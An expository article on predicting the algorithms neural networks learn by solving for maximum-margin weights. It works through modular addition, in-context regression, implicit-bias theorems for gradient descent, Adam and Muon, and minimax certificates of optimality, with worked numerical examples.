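# Predicting the algorithm a neural network learns by solving for its optimal weights

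## What it means to derive a network's algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to lower the network's error on example data. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network uses to reach its answers, and for most networks nobody knows it. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover these procedures. They usually do this by reverse engineering, which means studying a trained network's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input) until they can state an algorithm.

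A smaller body of work goes in the opposite direction and starts without a trained network. The researcher writes down the task, the architecture and the limits that training imposes, solves for the best weights under those limits, and identifies the algorithm they implement. The result is a derived mechanism, a prediction made from mathematics alone about how a network works internally. Experiments are then needed to check whether trained networks contain it.

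### Inspecting and solving

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. In a well-known success, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that adds numbers modulo 113. They found wave patterns of five frequencies in the weights and worked out a trigonometric algorithm that would use them. To test this, they removed the five frequencies, which left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The algorithm is an unusual way to add, and Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood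 it only in retrospect.

Inspection of this kind doesn't explain why training arrives at that algorithm rather than another. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) addresses that question for the same task by proving that the best possible weights for a simple kind of network are waves.

Reverse engineering also may not give a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The networks were small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations, and several incompatible ones passed the standard tests perfectly. Méloux and colleagues add that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. A derivation can fill that gap because it yields a specific candidate without relying on what a human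 finds natural. Its weakness is that it describes the best network, which training may never get near.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neuroscience has a similar pair of traditions. One starts from a hypothesis such as efficient coding, the idea that neurons reduce redundancy in sensory input, and deduces what the neurons should look like. The other dissects circuits. Simon and colleagues expect the two traditions in machine learning to inform each other, with interpretability finding phenomena for theory to explain.

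In the two best-known cases, researchers found the algorithm in trained networks before others derived it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a 2022 blog post by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, described the wave algorithm before Morwani and colleagues derived it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) matched trained networks to a step of gradient descent before *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved that step optimal. Both derivations therefore explain earlier observations, which is weaker evidence for the method than a successful forecast would be.

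### A small network for modular addition

In addition modulo p, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to the fruit fly because one can train thousands of these networks and still look at every weight.

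Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. This encoding carries no information about order or size, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 6, and any arithmetic structure in the weights must come from training. There are only p² possible pairs of input numbers, which is 49 for p = 7 and 12,769 for p = 113.

One hidden layer is enough. Each unit of that layer (a neuron) has three lists of p weights, u, v and w. On input (a, b) it adds u(a) and v(b), squares the sum, and multiplies the result by w(c) to get its contribution to the score of answer c:

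score of c = sum over all neurons of (u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

The network's answer is the c with the highest score. The squaring is necessary because without it, every score would be the sum of one term that depends only on a and another that depends only on b, and no set of such scores gets all the modular sums right. Many networks use a different nonlinearity, the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, but the square makes the algebra far easier.

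Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a task with a fixed set of possible answers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. The network's scores are converted to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, taking a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Weight decay, a common addition, also shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, which works much like a penalty on the total size of the weights.

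Pearce and colleagues illustrate the effect of such a penalty with a network that is trained to predict whether the first three of thirty binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. The network first fits its fixed training set of 1,200 strings by using all thirty digits, and does no better than chance on new strings. Then the penalty shrinks the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and accuracy on new strings rises sharply. Just before this, the training loss rises slightly in exchange for smaller weights.

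The margin is a second way to grade a network. On one question, it is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong answer. If the correct answer scores 5 and the others score 3, 1 and −2, the margin is 2. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin over all its questions. Maximizing the margin only makes sense at a fixed weight size. Doubling every weight in the network above multiplies every score, and therefore the margin, by eight (a factor of 4 from the square and 2 from w), but doesn't change the network's answers. The useful problem is therefore to find the weights with the largest margin among all weights of a given total size.

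### Regression from examples in the prompt

The other running task comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). The network receives a prompt of example pairs followed by a new input, (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_query), and must predict the y for the new x. Each x is a list of random numbers, 20 in the main experiments, and each y is a weighted sum of the entries of its x. Every y in a prompt uses the same weighting, a hidden vector w, and the experimenters draw a new w for each prompt. (This w is unrelated to the output weights of the addition network.) The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true y.

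Since w changes with every prompt, the network cannot store it and must contain a procedure for computing it from the examples. Solving a new task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Garg and colleagues checked whether memory could explain their results. Their transformer was trained on 32 million different hidden vectors, and using the best of those for each new prompt would still give an error of about 0.2. With 40 examples in the prompt, the trained network's error was 0.0006.

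The natural baseline is least squares, which picks the vector with the smallest total squared error on the examples, or the shortest such vector if several tie. When the y values contain no noise, no method does better on average, and the transformer came close to matching it. This result only describes the transformer's outputs, so it does not show that the network computes least squares internally.

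### The discrete Fourier transform

Suppose a neuron's list u, for a = 0 to 6, reads

1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22

It looks like noise, but it is cos(2π · 2a/7), a cosine that completes two full waves over the seven residues (the possible remainders). The discrete Fourier transform makes this visible. For each frequency j from 0 to 6 it multiplies the list, entry by entry, with a wave of that frequency and adds up the products:

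û(j) = sum over a of u(a) · e^(−2πi·ja/7)

The complex exponential is a compact way to handle a cosine and a sine together. For this list, the result is 3.5 at j = 2 and j = 5, and zero at the other five frequencies (or close to zero if the cosine values are rounded). Two entries are nonzero because cosines of frequency 2 and frequency 5 take the same values at the whole numbers, so they count as one frequency. Leaving out the constant, an odd p therefore has (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, which is 3 for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113. Shifting the wave sideways by some amount, called the phase, changes the entries' angles as complex numbers but not their sizes.

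The Fourier transform of a list with a single 1 and six 0s has size 1 at all seven frequencies. A weight list that singles out a particular number therefore has a transform spread evenly across the frequencies, unlike that of a pure wave, which is concentrated.

Cosine waves suit modular addition because both are periodic. For any prime p and whole number k from 1 to p − 1, the quantity cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) reaches its maximum exactly when c is the correct answer. The squared network can produce this quantity because squaring the sum of a cosine of a and a cosine of b gives, among other terms, a cosine of a + b. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) used this to write down explicit cosine weights that solve the task, and showed that training finds weights close to them. His construction leaves open whether any other weights would be better.

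### Why the task does not settle the algorithm

Other weights also work. Morwani and colleagues build a network of the same squared form that is a lookup table, with no wave structure in its weights. It uses two neurons for each pair (a, b). The first has u = 1 at a and v = 1 at b, with output weight ¼ on the correct answer; the second has u = 1 at a and v = −1 at b, with output weight −¼. When both inputs match, the two neurons contribute ¼ · 2² and −¼ · 0², which sum to 1. When only one input matches, they contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel, and when neither matches, both contribute zero. With 2p² neurons, the network gets every sum right, and the same construction would work equally well for a table of random answers.

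Even wave solutions vary widely. A network can solve the task with a single frequency, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, although its margin is then poor. For p = 113, this alone gives 56 solutions, which lie far apart in weight space according to a comment under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Other differences are trivial, since the function stays the same if we double a neuron's u and v and divide its w by 4, or if we reorder the neurons.

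"The best network for this task" means little until we specify what counts as best and what the network may use. A derivation has four inputs: the data distribution, the architecture, the objective, and a limit on the size of the weights or on the network's capacity. Changing any of these may change the predicted algorithm.

In regression, the architecture limits which algorithm the optimal weights can implement. Mahankali and colleagues studied a transformer reduced to one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the layer that compares the items of the input with one another. The best such layer predicts with a constant times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x), where the dot product xᵢ · x measures how well an example lines up with the new input. Apart from the constant, this is one of the crude baselines that the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues easily beat. A single linear layer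 cannot do much better because the ideal method requires inverting a matrix built from the examples, which the layer cannot do.

The algorithm also depends on some features of the data distribution, but not all. Mahankali and colleagues find that if the x values vary more in some directions than in others, the optimal layer rescales directions to compensate. If the y values come from a nonlinear rule instead of a linear one, then under mild conditions the layer still does the same linear computation, probably because it cannot use the extra structure.

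The effect of limiting weight size depends on which weights the penalty acts on. Pearce and colleagues report that their ReLU network for addition modulo 67 did not generalise to unseen pairs when they trained it directly, even with weight decay. It generalised only when they wrote at least one of its weight matrices as a product of smaller matrices and trained those instead.

Simon and colleagues give a similar list of the parts of a deep learning system: architecture, data, task and learning rule. A derivation of this kind replaces the learning rule with a limit on size or capacity, and that replacement needs a separate argument.

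### Four questions for comparing prediction and network

"The theory matches the trained network" can mean several things, and it helps to ask about them separately.

1. Does the network behave as predicted? That is, does it give the predicted outputs, ideally also on inputs unlike those it trained on?
2. Do its individual units have the predicted form? For addition, is each neuron's weight list a wave of a single frequency?
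3. Are the units present in the predicted numbers? How many frequencies appear, and how many neurons share each one?
4. Do the units combine by the predicted computation?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The lookup table gives the right output on every possible input but fails the second question. Experiments by McCracken and colleagues show that neurons can have the predicted form without the predicted number of frequencies. In a network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, the neurons are single-frequency waves and all the frequencies appear, as the optimum requires. When the network has a second hidden layer or learns its own coding of the inputs, the neurons are still waves, but far fewer frequencies appear. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, which uses 5 of 56 frequencies, is an example.

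The fourth question is the hardest to settle. Researchers have described two circuits for modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza, that both place a and b as points on a circle. The Clock then adds the two angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. Someone who looked only at how the network represents its inputs could not tell them apart. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, the answer depends partly on how finely one describes the computation.

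In the regression case, a single attention layer has no population of neurons to count, so the second and third questions become the single question of whether its weight matrices have the predicted entries. The entries can't be compared directly, because multiplying one product of matrices by a constant and dividing another by it leaves every output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues corrected for this before comparing trained weights with their construction, and found that the two agreed.

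## Why training should end near an optimal solution

Training lowers the loss step by step rather than solving for the best weights of a given size, and very different weights can bring the loss close to zero. The method therefore assumes that training ends near the maximum-margin solution, the weights with the largest dataset margin for their size. Mathematicians have proved parts of this assumption, and experimenters have to check the rest on trained networks.

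Most of the proofs concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^ν. The exponent ν is the network's degree, which is 3 for the small modular addition network. The normalized margin is the margin divided by the weight size to the power ν. It depends only on the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another.

### A classifier with two weights

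For example, a linear classifier might receive two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive output means one class and a negative output means the other. With a single output, the margin on a positive example is by convention the output itself. If the training data are the points (2, 0) and (0, 1), both in the positive class, their margins are 2w₁ and w₂, and the dataset margin is the smaller of the two. For weights of a fixed length, the dataset margin is largest when the two margins are equal, which means the weights point in the direction (1, 2). At length 1, this direction gives a margin of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the direction (1, 1).

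Now let the loss on each point be e^(−margin), which is nearly the same as cross-entropy once the margin is large, and add a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²). At the minimum both derivatives are zero, so

e^(−2w₁) = λw₁ and e^(−w₂) = 2λw₂

For λ = 0.01, the solution is about (1.96, 2.86), so w₁ is 0.69 times w₂. For λ = 0.000001, w₁ is 0.56 times w₂. As λ shrinks toward 0, the ratio tends to 0.5, which is its value in the maximum-margin direction.

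In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that the same result holds for any homogeneous network that can fit its training data with a positive margin. The loss is cross-entropy plus λ times a positive power of the weights' norm, which can be any consistent measure of their length. As λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimizer (the weights with the lowest possible loss) tends to the largest value the architecture allows, whatever the network's depth or width.

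When the weight size R is large, a network with normalized margin γ has a loss of roughly e^(−γR^ν). Two networks with the same loss therefore have roughly the same γR^ν, so the one with the larger margin has smaller weights and a smaller penalty. The argument holds only as λ approaches zero, because a sizeable penalty keeps R moderate, and the loss then depends on every example rather than almost entirely on those with the smallest margin.

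Morwani and colleagues start their derivation from this theorem, which describes the global minimizer but doesn't establish whether training finds it. Wei and colleagues proved that training does find it, but only for two-layer networks of infinite width, and with a modified gradient descent that in effect re-initializes a tiny share of the neurons at every step. Their proof also requires degree 2, so it would not cover the addition network at any width.

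They also ran a small experiment on finite networks, with 200 training examples and large initial weights. The network fitted the training data within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, the run with a penalty had a larger margin and better test accuracy than the run without one.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

Gradient descent can reach the same direction with no penalty at all. The two-point classifier has an exact solution for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Starting from zero, the weights at time t are

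w₁ = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t)

The weights first move in the direction (2, 1), because the point (2, 0) is farther from the origin and produces the larger gradient. But that point's margin also grows faster at first, so its gradient shrinks sooner and the second weight overtakes the first. The weights grow forever, but their direction converges, with the ratio of w₁ to w₂ falling from 2 at the start to 0.65 at t = 100 and 0.55 at t = 1,000,000, toward a limit of 0.5.

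Adding a third positive point at (2, 2) would not change the final direction. Its margin is 2w₁ + 2w₂, so its contribution to the gradient shrinks like 1/t³, while the contributions of the other two points shrink like 1/t.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear classifiers. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, then gradient descent with small enough steps, from any starting point, produces weights of the form

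w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the two-point example it is (½, 1). Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias because the loss does not explicitly reward a large margin. This bias depends on the loss falling off exponentially, as cross-entropy does. Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

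Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to deep networks. They proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, log(1/loss) divided by the weight size to the power ν never falls. This quantity is a smoothed version of the normalized margin, and the difference between the two vanishes as the weights grow. The proof covers only gradient flow for ReLU networks, but for smooth networks it also covers gradient descent with small steps. It extends to cross-entropy with many classes, so it applies to the addition network, whose squared neurons are smooth.

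A rising margin does not guarantee that the direction of the weights settles. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the weights circle forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction does settle for homogeneous networks built from the usual components, such as linear, convolutional and ReLU layers. They also showed that if such a network is smooth enough, the downhill direction of the loss lines up with the weights in the limit, so a further step only makes the weights longer.

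### Where the guarantee stops

For deep networks, these theorems show that training converges in direction to a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the maximum-margin problem, which is a weaker result than reaching a maximum margin. In the form used here, the problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. At a KKT point, the weights are a sum of the gradients of the examples' margins, each multiplied by a nonnegative coefficient, and the coefficient is zero for any example whose margin exceeds 1. In the two-point example, (½, 1) = ¼ · (2, 0) + 1 · (0, 1). The third point has a margin of 3 at these weights, so its coefficient is zero.

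For a linear classifier, every KKT point is the best solution. For a deeper network, the best solution is still a KKT point, but other KKT points can be worse, just as a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that training can end far from an optimal solution even with two training points and two ReLU neurons. The points are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class. Suppose the first neuron starts with a positive output weight and responds to both points, while the second responds to neither. The second neuron then gets no gradient and never changes, while the first grows without limit. Scaled to give a margin of 1, the network ends with input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2 on the first neuron, and zero weights on the second. The sum of its squared weights is 8. A network that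 uses one neuron for each point achieves the same margin with a sum of about 3.9, so training reaches less than half the available normalized margin.

The end point is not even a local optimum, because a slight change that brings in the unused neuron reduces the weight size. Standard random initialization produces this situation with a fixed positive probability. The shortfall can be made arbitrarily large by choosing two points that lie in more nearly opposite directions.

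Whether training reaches the maximum margin depends a good deal on the architecture. Vardi and colleagues prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach it. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, in the limit, every neuron receives a nonzero input on every example.

At depth 3, even that condition is not enough. One counterexample is a network whose output is the product of three weights times x₁, plus the product of three other weights times x₂. If it is trained on the single point (1, 1) and all six weights start equal, they stay equal by symmetry. Their squares must then sum to about 3.8 to reach a margin of 1, whereas a sum of 3 would be enough if the network used only one input. This network has degree 3, like the addition network, but its equal starting weights are a special case.

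Vardi and colleagues studied linear and ReLU neurons rather than the addition network, but their examples rule out a general theorem that every KKT point has the maximum margin. A derivation therefore has only partial support, with or without a penalty. With a vanishing penalty, the global minimizer has the maximum margin, but no theorem discussed here guarantees that training finds it for networks of practical size. Gradient descent without a penalty reaches a KKT point, which may be a poor solution.

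One can at least measure the gap in a given case by comparing the trained network's normalized margin with the largest possible margin, which a derivation usually gives. Morwani and colleagues did this for their squared network on modular addition, trained with a small penalty, and the margin approached the predicted maximum.

The other weakness is that the direction of the weights converges much more slowly than the loss. In the two-point example, the loss at t = 1,000,000 is about 0.000001, but the ratio of the weights is still 10% above its limit and doesn't come within 2% until about t = 10³⁰. Such slow convergence is typical. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t, while the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally falls only like 1/log t.

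The normalized margin also grows slowly in deep networks. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). At a constant learning rate, the normalized margin reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

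Soudry and colleagues saw a similar drift in an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory explains the lower error by the slowly growing margin, and the higher loss by the growing weights, which make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

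Real training runs stop far from the limit that the theorems describe, so a mechanism derived from the optimal weights is useful only if its main features, such as single-frequency weights, appear long before the direction of the weights has fully converged.

### Other optimizers and other norms

All of this concerns plain gradient descent and the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the weight vector. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. If we train the two-point classifier with sign descent, starting from zero, the weights stay on the diagonal (1, 1) and so never approach (1, 2).

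Sign descent maximizes a different margin, one that measures weight size by the L∞ norm, the largest absolute weight. Under this norm, (1, 1) has a normalized margin of 1, which is the maximum, but every direction between (1, 1) and (1, 2) achieves the same margin. So changing the norm can change the predicted solution and can also leave several solutions tied.

Few large models are trained by plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common alternative, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so it resembles sign descent. Soudry and colleagues observed that Adam did not converge to the L2 maximum-margin direction on a small dataset. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update equally strong in every direction.

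Gronich and Vardi (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam tends toward KKT points of the L∞ margin problem. Muon tends toward KKT points of the margin problem that uses the spectral norm of the network's weight matrices instead. A matrix's spectral norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

Their experiments on two-layer networks, trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, supported this. Plain gradient descent, the Adam-like methods and Muon each achieved the largest margin in their own norm. Among the L∞ methods, sign descent with momentum achieved a larger margin than Adam, which is expected if Adam's bias comes from its resemblance to sign descent.

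The theorem covers only two-class classification and assumes that the direction of the weights converges, which nobody has proved for Adam or Muon. The learning rate must also decay, and for a network of degree 3 it must fall faster than t^(−2/3). The theorem allows squared neurons, but for ReLU networks it requires an extra condition that Gronich and Vardi's own ReLU experiments appeared to violate.

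Adam's formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. Gradients shrink toward zero during training, so the constant dominates in the infinite limit, and an earlier proof that included it led to the L2 margin. Gronich and Vardi omit it because it is usually negligible over the length of a real run.

Engineers often train the matrices with Muon and the remaining weights with Adam. The norm is then a mixture of the two optimizers' norms, and the ratio of their learning rates sets the proportions. Changing that ratio can therefore change which weights a derivation should predict.

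AdamW is a variant of Adam that shrinks every weight directly at each step. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that if AdamW converges, it can only converge to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The bound is 1/λ because Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, the decay pulls it back by the learning rate times λ times its value, and the two balance when the weight's magnitude reaches 1/λ. This is again an L∞ constraint, even though people often describe weight decay as an L2 penalty.

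Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, analysed modular addition with the L∞ norm because of this result. They proved that squared networks that fit the training pairs with small L∞ norm also generalize. A training set whose size grows roughly as p^(5/3), out of p² pairs in total, is enough. The theorem does not establish that the neurons are waves.

A derivation that assumes plain gradient descent and the L2 norm does not apply to a network trained with Adam or Muon, unless the same weights are also optimal in the norm associated with that optimizer. The safest remedy is to add an explicit norm penalty to the loss. The optimizer then affects whether training reaches the best weights, but not which weights are best. The theorem of Wei and colleagues holds for any norm, and Morwani and colleagues penalized the L2,3 norm, which suits networks of degree 3.

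Many real networks are not homogeneous, because skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break the scaling rule, and so do most bias terms. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, whose deviation from the scaling rule grows more slowly with weight size than their output does. If the loss becomes small enough relative to that deviation, the margin again rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point.

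But the KKT point belongs to a simplified network that keeps only the terms that dominate at very large weights. If a network's output were w³ + w, the theorem would describe w³. The w term is a ten-thousandth of the w³ term at w = 100, but a quarter of it at w = 2. So when a network has moderate weights and a derivation drops the lower-order terms, the result of Cai and colleagues justifies that derivation only as an approximation.

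### Regression has no margin

In-context regression needs a different argument. Its best weights have a finite size because squared loss penalizes outputs that are too large as well as too small, so doubling the weights of a good solution makes it worse.

The small example can also be solved by minimizing squared error, with a target value of 1 for every point. With the points (2, 0) and (0, 1), the solution is (½, 1), which fits both exactly and happens to lie in the maximum-margin direction. Adding the point (2, 2) moves the solution to (⅓, ⅓), although that point had no effect on the classifier's final direction. Under squared loss, the solution depends on averages over all the data instead of on the hardest examples.

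Which argument applies depends on how the experimenter poses the task. Mohamadi and colleagues also studied modular addition as a regression task, in which the network receives a, b and a proposed answer c, and must output p if c is correct and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic is the same, but the loss now has a finite target and does not involve a margin.

For in-context regression, the derivation solves for the weights that minimize the expected loss, which is the average over every prompt the data distribution can produce. Experimenters draw new prompts throughout training, so gradient descent optimizes something close to this average. The expected loss may have only one minimizer, apart from rescalings of the weights that leave the outputs unchanged, so the result need not depend on an implicit bias toward one of many perfect fits. One must still prove that training finds the minimizer, and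 researchers have done so for some forms of linear attention.

If training reuses a fixed set of examples that is too small to determine the weights, many different weights can again fit the data. In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero then converges to the solution with the smallest norm, but starting elsewhere can lead to a different solution. For a linear classifier, the limit does not depend on the starting weights.

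## How to solve for the maximum-margin network

For classification, a derivation needs the weights with the largest margin. A numerical search can't guarantee finding them, because even a small network has thousands of weights, and better ones may still exist when the search stops improving. Morwani and colleagues instead guess a good network and prove that no other network of the same size has a larger margin. The proof also shows what every other optimal network must look like.

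### The margin as a game

The dataset margin, which is the lowest margin on any data point, is also the lowest average margin that any weighting of the data points can produce, because the average is lowest when all the weight is on the points with the lowest margin. If q stands for such a weighting (a probability distribution over the data points) and θ for a network's weights, the problem becomes

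maximum over θ of the minimum over q of (average margin of θ under q)

where the total size of θ is at most 1. This resembles a game in which one player picks a network, and an opponent who has seen the network picks the data to test it on.

Now suppose we have a network θ* and a distribution q* that are each optimal against the other. This means that q* gives weight only to points where θ* has its lowest margin, and that no network of size 1 has a higher average margin under q* than θ* does. Then for any other network θ,

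lowest margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ under q* ≤ average margin of θ* under q* = lowest margin of θ*

The first step holds because a minimum never exceeds an average. The second holds because θ* is optimal against q*, and the equality holds because q* is optimal against θ*. So θ* has the maximum margin, and anyone can use the pair (θ*, q*) to check this without repeating the search.

The two-point classifier from the previous section has such a certificate. Its margins are 2w₁ on the point (2, 0) and w₂ on the point (0, 1), and q* puts a weight of 1/5 on the first point and 4/5 on the second. The average margin is then 0.4w₁ + 0.8w₂. Among vectors (w₁, w₂) of length 1, this is largest in the direction (1, 2), where it equals 0.89. Both margins are also 0.89 there, which completes the certificate. The weights 1/5 and 4/5 are in the same ratio as the KKT coefficients ¼ and 1 found earlier.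 Equal weights on the points would not give a certificate, because the average margin would then be largest in the direction (2, 1), where the margins are 1.79 and 0.45, and an opponent would move all the weight to the second point to lower the average.

### From a network to one neuron

Checking that θ* is optimal against q* still seems to require a search over all the weights at once. Morwani and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that each score in a network with one hidden layer is a sum over neurons. Suppose for now that there are only two possible answers, so the margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the other one. The margin is then also a sum over neurons. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the network's average margin under q* is the sum of each neuron's separate average contribution.

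Each neuron is also homogeneous, so multiplying its weights by s multiplies its contribution by s^ν. Let γ be the largest average contribution that a single neuron of size 1 can make, and let s₁, s₂, … be the sizes of the neurons in some network. Then

average margin ≤ γ · (s₁^ν + s₂^ν + …)

We can measure the network's total size by the L2,ν norm, which is the ν-th root of the sum in brackets. A network of size 1 then has an average margin of at most γ, and it reaches γ only if every neuron with nonzero weights is a scaled copy of a best single neuron. This reduces the search over thousands of weights to a search over the weights of one neuron.

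The average stays the same however we divide the total among the best neurons. The certificate depends on this freedom, because the neurons must be mixed in proportions that give every point with nonzero weight in q* the same margin. A different exponent removes the freedom. For example, in a network of degree 3 under the ordinary L2 norm, the sum of cubes is largest when a single neuron has all the weight, and one neuron may do badly on half the data. This is why Morwani and colleagues penalize the L2,3 norm instead of the L2 norm, although few people use it in practice.

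This conflict disappears at degree 2, because the L2,2 norm is then the ordinary L2 norm. Two-layer ReLU networks have degree 2. Chizat and Bach (2020) studied them in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* by describing a very wide network as a mixture of neurons rescaled to size 1, where each neuron's share is proportional to the square of its original size. The margin on each data point is linear in these shares, so finding the best mixture is a convex problem, which has no inferior local optima. They proved that if gradient flow on an infinitely wide network starts with neurons in every direction and converges to a mixture, then under some technical conditions that mixture has the maximum margin. It is still an open question whether gradient flow always converges, and the proof relies on the degree being 2.

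The margin is also linear at degree ν if the shares are proportional to s^ν. The minimax theorem then guarantees that a certificate exists for any finite dataset if the network is wide enough. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find q*, so one has to guess it.

### Parity of two inputs

Sparse parity is a small task on which the method can be carried out in full. The input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k particular entries. If k = 2 and those entries are the first two, the answer is y = x₁x₂, which is +1 if the two are the same and −1 if they differ.

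Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …)², and multiplies the result by one output weight, w₊, for the answer "same" and another, w₋, for "different". The network has degree 3, so the matching norm is L2,3. Flipping the signs of coordinates turns any input into any other, so the natural guess for q* weights all inputs equally.

On an input with answer y, one neuron adds y(w₊ − w₋) times its square to the margin. When we expand the square, multiply by y = x₁x₂ and average over all inputs, every term vanishes except the one that contains x₁x₂:

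average contribution = 2u₁u₂(w₊ − w₋)

Weight on an irrelevant input makes the neuron larger without raising this average. So does anything the two output weights have in common, which means the best neuron has w₋ = −w₊. If β = √2 · w₊, the output weights have length |β|, and the problem is to maximize 2√2 · u₁u₂β subject to u₁² + u₂² + β² = 1. A product of three numbers with a fixed sum of squares is largest when all three have the same magnitude, here 1/√3. The maximum is

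γ = 2√2 / (3√3) = 2√(2/27) ≈ 0.544

The product u₁u₂β must be positive, so there are two kinds of neuron. If u₁ and u₂ have the same sign, the neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)² up to a constant and raises the score of "same". If they have opposite signs, it computes (x₁ − x₂)² and raises the score of "different".

Neither kind is enough by itself, as their margins on the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ show:

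| x₁, x₂ | Correct answer | (x₁ + x₂)² alone | (x₁ − x₂)² alone | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | same | 1.089 | 0 | 0.544 |
| −1, −1 | same | 1.089 | 0 | 0.544 |
| +1, −1 | different | 0 | 1.089 | 0.544 |
| −1, +1 | different | 0 | 1.089 | 0.544 |

Each neuron alone has the best possible average margin, 0.544, but its margin is zero on half the inputs. In the equal mixture, each neuron has size 0.794, the cube root of ½, so it contributes half as much as it does alone. Every input then has a margin of 0.544, so weighting the inputs equally is optimal against this network, and the two neurons are a maximum-margin solution. Together they compute the product, because (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂.

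Under the ordinary L2 norm, the same two neurons would each have size 0.707, and their margin would be 0.385. A single neuron could still average 0.544, so the equal weighting would no longer prove that the mixture is optimal, though the mixture might still be.

### What one certificate says about all optimal networks

Suppose another network of size 1 also has a lowest margin of γ. Its average margin under q* is then at least γ, and no network of size 1 can have an average above γ, so its average is exactly γ. All of its neurons must therefore be scaled copies of best single neurons. Its margin must also be exactly γ on every point with positive weight under q*, because a higher margin on any of these points would raise the average above γ.

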